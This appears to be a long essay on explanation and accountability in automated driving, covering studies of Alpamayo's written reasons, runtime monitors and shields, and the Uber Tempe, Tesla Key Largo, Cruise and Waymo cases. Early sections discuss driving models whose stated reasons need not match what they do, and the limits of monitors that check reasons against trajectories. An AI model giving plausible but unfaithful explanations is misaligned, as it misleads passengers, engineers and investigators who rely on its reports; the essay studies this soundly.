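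The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Uber's simulator looks unlike the real roads on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo, and this difference probably made the model rely more on the text and less on its cameras, so Nguyen and colleagues call their effects upper bounds. They also tested braking, whereas Alpamayo's worst results in the other study concerned left and right. Together, the experiments suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's words can change what the car does, especially when the images are unclear, but that the images usually determine its actions.

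Stronger influence also makes mistaken reasons more dangerous. A car that acts on a false sentence such as "the road is clear" can kill someone. The mistake is harmless if the car ignores its reasons, but then the sentence explains nothing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model offers both faithfulness and robustness, and suggest detecting false statements before they affect the trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that compare the reason with the trajectory as the car drives, using 150 examples from Alpamayo 1.5. Such a monitor could catch a mismatch, such as a stated left turn followed by a right turn, but not a false reason that the car follows.

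### Readable terms, reconstructed reasons and written reasons

Engineers can explain a manoeuvre in several ways, and each supports a different claim. The readable terms of the Munich planner's score explain it faithfully because the planner calculates the score from them, but they do not explain the neural network behind the risk estimates.

An engineer can reconstruct a driving model's reasons after the event by altering a recorded scene many times and noting which changes affect the trajectory. One version might remove a cyclist, and another a lane marking. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) recommends two widely used techniques of this sort, LIME and SHAP, for complex models. Such methods can work on a model that gives no reasons in words, but their results are approximations and depend on which changes the engineer tries.

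Alpamayo generates its reason before the trajectory, so the reason could help cause the trajectory, which a later reconstruction cannot do. A monitor can also check the reason before the car moves. But the experiments show that a reason generated first does not necessarily cause the trajectory. To test whether it does, engineers have to alter the reason or the scene, so they still need the methods used for reconstruction.

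### Who needs which explanation

| Person | What they need | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Reassurance, or a warning in time to act | A short reason before the manoeuvre |
| Engineer | The fault, so that they can repair it | Planner terms and experiments that change one input at a time |
| Investigator | A record of what the car detected and did | Time-stamped sensor and control data |
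| Court | The cause of the harm and a standard to judge it by | The record, tests of what would have prevented the crash, and the law |

A single sentence cannot serve all four groups. Farooq and Iqbal want designers to get detailed information about the model and its training data, and users to get simple explanations of what the system can and cannot do. They also warn that a simplified explanation can give people misplaced confidence.

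IEEE drew similar distinctions in its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001. It sets separate requirements for users, the wider public, certification bodies, accident investigators and legal experts, each with levels from 0 to 5. For users, level 3 requires a brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation.

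The standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information that is relevant to the causes of an action, in a form the recipient can understand. Alpamayo's sentences have the right form for level 3, but the evidence from Manalu and colleagues suggests that a company would struggle to show that they are reliably relevant to the causes of the car's actions.

Investigators rely mostly on recorders, which store measurements instead of reasons. Many cars have an event data recorder that saves information such as speed and braking in a crash. US rules don't require carmakers to install one, but they specify what an installed recorder must store. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten.

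For automated lane-keeping systems, United Nations Regulation 157 requires a second device, which records when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can use these records to establish whether the human or the system was driving. Neither rule requires the car to save its camera images, the trajectories it rejected or its stated reasons. With only the required data, an investigator could show that a car did not brake for a pedestrian, but not whether it had detected them.

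A court needs more than a complete record of a crash, because the record doesn't settle whether the car should have behaved differently. A written reason could mislead a jury, since a sentence about yielding to a pedestrian sounds like evidence of care. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't depend on what a system writes. It uses an agent's behaviour and variations on the scene to estimate how far the agent seems to have been acting to bring about a certain result. This may help establish responsibility after unintended harm, but someone must first model the scene and the actions available to the car.

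### What explanations do to the people in the car

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. People preferred to hear only the reason. Hearing both led to the safest driving but made people feel worse.

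The timing of an explanation also matters. For *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues gave 32 people simulated rides with an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, or none. In a fourth condition, people could approve or reject the action after hearing the explanation. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car. The researchers found no difference in anxiety or mental workload.

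Explanations can also lower trust when they contain errors. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues ran a simulated driving study with 232 participants, putting errors into some of the car's explanations while keeping its driving the same. The errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car and led them to rate its driving as worse.

Those participants were wrong in one sense, since the car drove equally well. But a false explanation can be a sign of faulty perception, and a passenger has few other signs. The opposite mistake, trusting a car because its explanations sound sensible, is more worrying. Researchers prepared the explanations in all three experiments, so the results show how people react to an explanation regardless of what produced it. A model like ORION, whose reasons sound sensible but have no meaningful effect on the car, could therefore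 raise trust as much as a model whose reasons do affect how it drives.

### Should anyone accept an opaque driver?

Some people think good results are enough without an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of a medical system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. A supporter of opaque cars could add that human drivers also explain themselves badly, and could point to Waymo's low crash rates. On this view, it would be wrong to hold back a car that would save lives just because nobody can interpret it.

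The comparison with aspirin has limits. Aspirin stays the same after the trial, whereas a company can change its driving software every few weeks, so its crash statistics may partly reflect software no longer in use. Rare harms take longest to measure, which is why Mobileye's researchers looked for a proof rather than relying on test miles. An average can also hide a fault that affects only a few people. A fleet might have an excellent record and still regularly miss road workers in high-visibility clothing, as the vision system tested by Koopman's team did.

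Engineers can find such faults by testing, without an explanation, as Koopman's team did. Critics of opaque systems who say that nobody can find, contest or repair these faults without explanations therefore overstate the difficulty of finding them. Engineers can also often repair a learned system by adding training examples, without knowing exactly what went wrong. But they need some idea of what to test, and without an explanation they cannot be sure that the new examples fixed the cause and not just the cases they tried.

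The critics' point about contesting a decision is harder to answer. Suppose a car passes a cyclist too closely and knocks them down. The company can reply, perhaps correctly, that its cars hit fewer cyclists than human drivers do, but the cyclist wants to know why this car left so little room and whether it should have. The company can't answer either question with only a crash rate.

It is also uncertain how much performance a system loses by being understandable. Farooq and Iqbal cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes and that people should use interpretable models for important decisions. Her best-known example is predicting from a person's record whether they will commit another crime. Driving from camera images is much harder to reduce to a few readable rules, as Tesla found before it scrapped its older code.

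The experiments on Alpamayo do not fully support either position. Written reasons do not answer the critics' objection to opaque driving models, because if a reason did not influence the trajectory, an engineer who relies on it will repair the wrong fault and the cyclist will contest the wrong decision. But it would also be a mistake to dismiss the sentences, since they named objects that were really there and, in Alpamayo 1.5, had a measurable effect on the car, which an engineer can test.

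### A learned driver inside fixed rules

Hasuo proposed a compromise for Mobileye's safety distances, in which the learned model drives while a simpler program checks its actions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) surveys attempts to make driving models' words and actions agree, and finds that these attempts rely on training and rewards, which encourage consistency but don't guarantee it. Constraints that a car is certain to obey come mainly from rules and "shields" outside the model.

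A shield checks each proposed action against a model of what could happen next and blocks the action if it is too dangerous. Cano Córdoba built shields for simulated cars, including one for automated parking among pedestrians. Some shields block every action that could lead to a collision in the worst case. Others allow an action if the probability of a collision is below a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Cano Córdoba also designed shields that still work when sensor data arrive late, because late data may show where a pedestrian was a moment ago rather than where they are now.

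As with Hasuo's monitor, investigators get a clear answer whenever the shield intervenes. Engineers can also prove properties of the shield that they cannot prove of the driving model. Those proofs hold as long as the sensors have missed nobody and the car's surroundings behave as the shield's model assumes.

The shield does not make the model's choices among permitted actions any less opaque. Suppose the shield blocks any pass that leaves a cyclist less than a metre of room. If the model gives most cyclists two metres but those riding at dusk only 1.1, the shield never intervenes and records no violation. The model may write that it is "giving the cyclist space" in both cases, which would be true but would not reveal the difference.

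## When a human is the backup: the Tempe and Key Largo crashes

A shield is a software backup for a learned driver, but a far more common backup is a person who watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Tesla sells its driver assistance on the condition that the driver does this, and companies that test unfinished systems usually put a safety operator behind the wheel. Two fatal crashes, one in Arizona in 2018 and one in Florida in 2019, give reasons to doubt that keeping a licensed human in charge at every moment is enough to ensure accountability.

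### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 44 mph. An automated driving system that Uber was developing had control of the car, and one safety operator sat behind the wheel. The car hit and killed her.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the Tempe crash from the car's data.

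| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
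| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software registers an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The operator turns the wheel |

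The radar first detected Herzberg about 107 metres away, almost four times the distance the car needed for a hard stop. Several design choices used up that margin, and most of them had a reason.

The software predicted where an object would go from its past movements and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for instance, normally follows the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier movements. Engineers may have wanted to prevent a wrong classification from distorting the next prediction. But this meant the software repeatedly discarded the best evidence of danger, which was Herzberg's steady movement from left to right.

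Uber's software also did not assume that people cross away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never consistently classified Herzberg as one. Some limit is reasonable, because a car that expects everyone beside the road to step out will brake constantly. But Uber knew about jaywalkers. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

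Uber's software delayed braking in response to false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster build-up of braking than the software allowed, the car waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. It did not alert the operator that the wait had begun. If braking could no longer prevent the crash after the wait, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had some reason to fear needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

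A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the one-second delay mattered far less than the car's failure to brake in the four seconds before it, when the car could have stopped comfortably short of Herzberg. The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, but kept to its limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

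Volvo's factory system could also warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was judging its own product, but the British group Thatcham Research got similar results on a test track with a dummy.

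By December 2018, Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It had also removed the one-second delay, kept each object's history when its classification changed, and accounted for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Most of the trade-offs that had seemed unavoidable in March were therefore problems engineers could solve within months. Part of the trade-off was lower speed, since Uber now tested at no more than 25 mph and could not say how often the new software would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

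### The operator

Uber relied on one person to cover all these gaps. The operator had to keep both hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the operator, with a tablet to make note-taking easier. This let the company put more cars on the road with the same staff.

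According to the NTSB, the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, including one glance of 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time.

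A camera had filmed the operator on every shift, but investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had watched her recordings. Supervisors did review some recordings, usually after a complaint, and between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They fired nine and retrained the rest.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor, Sheila Polk, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and no Uber engineer or manager was charged. But a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years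 of supervised probation.

### How well people watch

Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at backing up automated systems. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automation leaves humans to monitor a process that rarely goes wrong, which they do poorly, and to take over in an emergency with skills they no longer practise. The NTSB reviews later research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial plants, and concludes that operators are more likely to miss a failure when the system is more reliable. A safety operator whose car failed every ten minutes would stay alert, but after 73 trips round the same 11-mile loop, Vasquez had little reason to expect a failure on the next one.

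Drivers also need time to take over. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

After the crash, Uber installed a camera to check where drivers are looking, but *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) suggests that such cameras solve only part of the problem. On a test track, participants supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits or reminded them to keep watching. A driver who sees an obstacle but expects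 the car to brake may wait too long.

None of this excuses streaming a television show at the wheel, which is a choice rather than a lapse of attention. But a company that has already caught 18 operators using their phones can predict that others will too, and should not design its car as though the operator will always be watching the road.

### Key Largo

George McGee was an ordinary Tesla customer, unlike the Tempe operator, who was an employee with three weeks of training. On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with its Level 2 system, Autopilot, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), McGee pressed the accelerator, which suspended the limit, and reached 62 mph.

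McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They alleged three design defects, which the legal education company Quimbee summarises:

- When Autopilot shut off because a driver had kept their hands off the wheel too long, the driver could restart it at once by shifting into park and back into drive.
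- Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided motorways with limited access, but drivers could switch it on wherever there were lane markings.
- Autopilot neither warned McGee nor braked for the obstacles ahead.

They also said that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. Judge Beth Bloom threw out two other claims but sent these to a jury. McGee had admitted to driving unsafely, but Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make McGee solely responsible, partly because McGee testified to having expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She added that owners might struggle to find the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

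In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

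The two sides disagree about how much Tesla must pay under the verdict. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full $129 million in compensation, so the $200 million in punitive damages stands (Michigan Public, 2025).

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending that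 month.

### The missing crash data

After a crash, a Tesla's computer packages its recordings into a "snapshot", from which the company can make a video of what Autopilot detected and commanded. The plaintiffs started asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent a snapshot.

According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had held it all along. The plaintiffs also said the car's logs would prove its radar had detected the parked SUV from more than 350 feet away.

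Electrek (2025) accuses Tesla of lying and covering up for Autopilot, but Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy them. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' resulting costs, but refused to treat the alleged defect as proven. Tesla has since argued that the jury should never have heard about the episode.

Even on the milder reading, the best evidence about Autopilot's part in the crash stayed on its maker's servers for more than five years, and the family got it only because a second copy survived in the car. Rules about what a car must record do little for accountability if nobody outside the company can access the recording.

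### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator often protects the system and its makers instead, by absorbing the blame when something goes wrong, even with little real control over what happened. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew with little more than four minutes to work out what was wrong.

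The outcome in Tempe fits this pattern, since the only person convicted had no say in the software. Vasquez did not choose the one-second delay, the silent handover, the disabled Volvo brakes or the empty passenger seat. But the pattern fits her less well than the Air France pilots, because she had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and voluntarily gave up control. It is fair to blame her, but hard to see why nobody else had to defend in court the choices that made her the last safeguard.

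In Key Largo, the blame spread further, even though McGee had more control than most supervisors, with a foot on the accelerator. Part of the explanation is that a civil jury can divide fault into percentages, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. (British law takes a different route and gives the users of approved self-driving cars immunity for how the car drives.)

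Who the victims were also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted before the trial that Autopilot had been implicated in more than a dozen American deaths, but no litigated case had led to a significant finding of liability against Tesla. A company can tell a driver who sues that the driver agreed to watch the road, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had made no such agreement.

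### Tracking and tracing the two crashes

Under the tracking condition of meaningful human control, a car's behaviour should change when the relevant facts and human reasons change. Uber's car did not meet this condition. For much of the approach, its software based its predictions on the changing labels it gave Herzberg and not on her movement, so it would have made the same predictions if she had been standing still in the next lane.

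The Tesla is a harder case because it did respond to its driver, speeding up when McGee pressed the accelerator. McGee presumably wanted to get home sooner, not to drive through a junction into a parked car, so the system carried out the command without serving its purpose. But a car that can override the accelerator takes control away from its driver, who may need to speed up to escape danger. Other drivers have overridden Autopilot in the same way. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas had fully pressed the accelerator before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

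Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may justly hold them to account for it. In Key Largo, the driver and Tesla's engineers each met only one of these requirements. McGee accepted the duty to watch but misjudged what Autopilot would do, and the engineers knew its limits but left the duty to him.

The Tempe crash shows a weakness in the tracing condition. Vasquez had learned the system's limitations in training and knew that using a phone could get her fired, so she arguably satisfied the condition on her own. If one such person is enough, a company can meet the condition by training its operators well, without changing any of its dangerous design choices. A stricter version would require someone with that knowledge at each point where people made an important choice. Uber might have failed that version, because it had no safety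 division and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

### Drivers who knew the rules

Tesla and its supporters think the jury got Key Largo wrong. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), the company said McGee was speeding, searching for a phone and overriding the car's system, and had taken responsibility. Tesla (2025) told the court that it had given clear and repeated warnings, which McGee neither read nor followed, and that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019.

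The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that if a manufacturer that offers one safety feature becomes liable for leaving out others, it may offer none, and people whom the feature would have saved will die. The brief also describes a trade-off that Uber's engineers would have recognised. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

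This last point is a good reply to the third alleged defect but not to the other two, because keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads or checking that the driver is looking ahead causes no phantom braking. Tesla and the Chamber reply that neither feature was standard in 2019. That is true, but General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017. Also in 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

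The warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a driver can know they must watch the road and still believe that the car will brake, as many of the drivers on the test track evidently did. If a company can foresee that mistake, warning drivers against it is a poor substitute for designing the car to tolerate it.

The argument about innovation is a prediction, and neither brief measures how liability has affected safety technology. Liability could equally push companies to improve driver monitoring, as Tesla began doing with cabin cameras in 2021. The objection to the size of the award is stronger. Punitive damages of almost five times the company's share of the compensation are hard to foresee, and a company that cannot estimate the cost of a mistake may hold back a product that would do more good than harm. Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because it could reasonably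 find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The three attorneys general asked the appeals court to cap these damages at three times the compensation if it upholds the verdict, which would limit the uncertainty but still penalise the company.

### What individual engineers owe the public

People at Uber and Tesla chose the braking limits and decided where Autopilot would switch on. Jason Borenstein, Joseph Herkert and Keith Miller, who write on engineering ethics, argue that these people have duties of their own. Engineering codes require them to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, and an employer's instructions do not remove that duty.

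*Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics* (2019) criticises the literature for concentrating on single vehicles, and asks designers to consider the whole system of cars, people and institutions around them. It recommends a set of principles called "the Rules", which co-author Miller helped to write. Under these, everyone who designs or deploys a computing system is answerable for the effects they could reasonably foresee, and nobody's responsibility shrinks because more people are involved. Moral responsibility, unlike the damages a jury divides by percentage, does not have to add up to 100, so McGee's recklessness would not change the duties of Tesla's engineers.

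Before the Tempe crash, an engineer who set the one-second delay could assume that an operator was watching. A manager who removed the second operator could assume that the software would handle most hazards. Whoever approved switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking could assume both. Each decision looks tolerable if the other safeguards work. An engineer who takes the duty to the public seriously therefore has to ask what the rest of the system is doing, including the parts that belong to other teams.

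Warning a company about a safety problem may not be enough to make it act. The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the Tempe crash to warn that the test cars were routinely having accidents. He recommended, among other things, putting two people back in each car. Uber did so only after Herzberg's death. It also introduced a procedure that lets any employee report a safety concern and ask the company to suspend testing.

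## Driverless fleets: Cruise in San Francisco and Waymo's school bus recall

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had no passengers or safety operator on board. In Tempe, most of the blame had fallen on the operator, but here anyone who wanted an explanation had to get it from the company.

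Cruise (2024) eventually published two reports it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed what Cruise had told officials about it. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and disagreed with some of their conclusions.

### The crash at Fifth and Market

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

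| Seconds | Speed of the Cruise car | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane for the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | about 15 mph | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
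| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | rising to 7.7 mph | The car sets off again and drags her |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She did get out of its way, but Koopman thinks the car may still have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect them. Almost five seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan showed that they might collide. But the motion planner checked only whether either of them would get in the car's own way, so the car kept going.

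Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the woman if it had commanded braking when she landed in its lane. No human could have reacted that fast, since drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It added that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because that collision happened two seconds before the last moment for braking. Koopman objects that the standard keeps changing, with the car judged as a highly skilled machine when it speeds up towards a pedestrian and as an ordinary driver when it fails to brake.

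### Why it drove on

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible. Another vehicle can hit a car that has stopped in a traffic lane, its passengers have to step out among moving cars, and it may block an ambulance. Cruise also had its own reason to clear the road, because its cars had repeatedly stalled in San Francisco's streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects the resulting criticism influenced the design.

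Cruise's software based the car's response on the estimated severity of a collision. If it had detected that the front of the car had hit a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software instead classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the outermost lane.

The software calculated where the impact was from the positions it had tracked just before. By then the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car. A map error made this mistake worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car tried to find somewhere else to stop.

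A side camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because her body's resistance caused a mismatch in its wheel speeds, which the software mistakenly identified as a vehicle fault. Without that mismatch, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no failed sensor and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car followed its design, but the design had no way to represent a person who was close by and out of sight. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, yet it did not treat losing her as a reason to stay still. Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until the system knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. That would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane for several minutes after a trivial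 bump, which seems a small drawback. The term "minimal risk condition" may encourage moving too soon, because it means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk.

Cruise had contractors in Arizona watching remotely, but they did not supervise any one car continuously. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving because Cruise's design did not require it to wait for them. According to a colleague's notes, one of them had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

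Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety operators too soon. The Tempe crash makes it doubtful that an operator would have prevented the first impact, but an operator could have noticed running someone over even without watching the road. Exponent concedes that an attentive human would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The initial impact is therefore easier to excuse by comparison with human drivers than the car's decision to keep driving.

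### What Cruise told officials

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Within minutes, Cruise had a video that showed otherwise, and its leaders spent much of the night trying to correct the story. At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director posted in an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this by morning, but Cruise's press team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" her.

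Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each group of outsiders learned on October 3.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | Did Cruise point out the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended at the impact | No |
| Mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA | The full video, over a poor connection, and a copy within hours | No |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, but the DMV said it saw only part | No |
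| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video | Yes |

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. But notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA record a company lawyer calling the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had an answer ready in case anyone asked. Cruise also did not mention the dragging in its written reports to NHTSA until the third, a month after the crash.

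The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

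Cruise recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash, forced Cruise off the road. If so, the heaviest penalty was for what the company said afterwards, while the decision to let a car move without knowing where its victim was led only to a software update.

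### A courteous car and a school bus

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be about to cross. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of the incident from the news. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA investigators reasoned that the fleet had very probably done the same thing before, because it was covering about two million miles a week, and they opened an investigation.

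Waymo explained the problem in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. The feature caused no known trouble until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on to get out of the way while the bus's stop arm was still extended.

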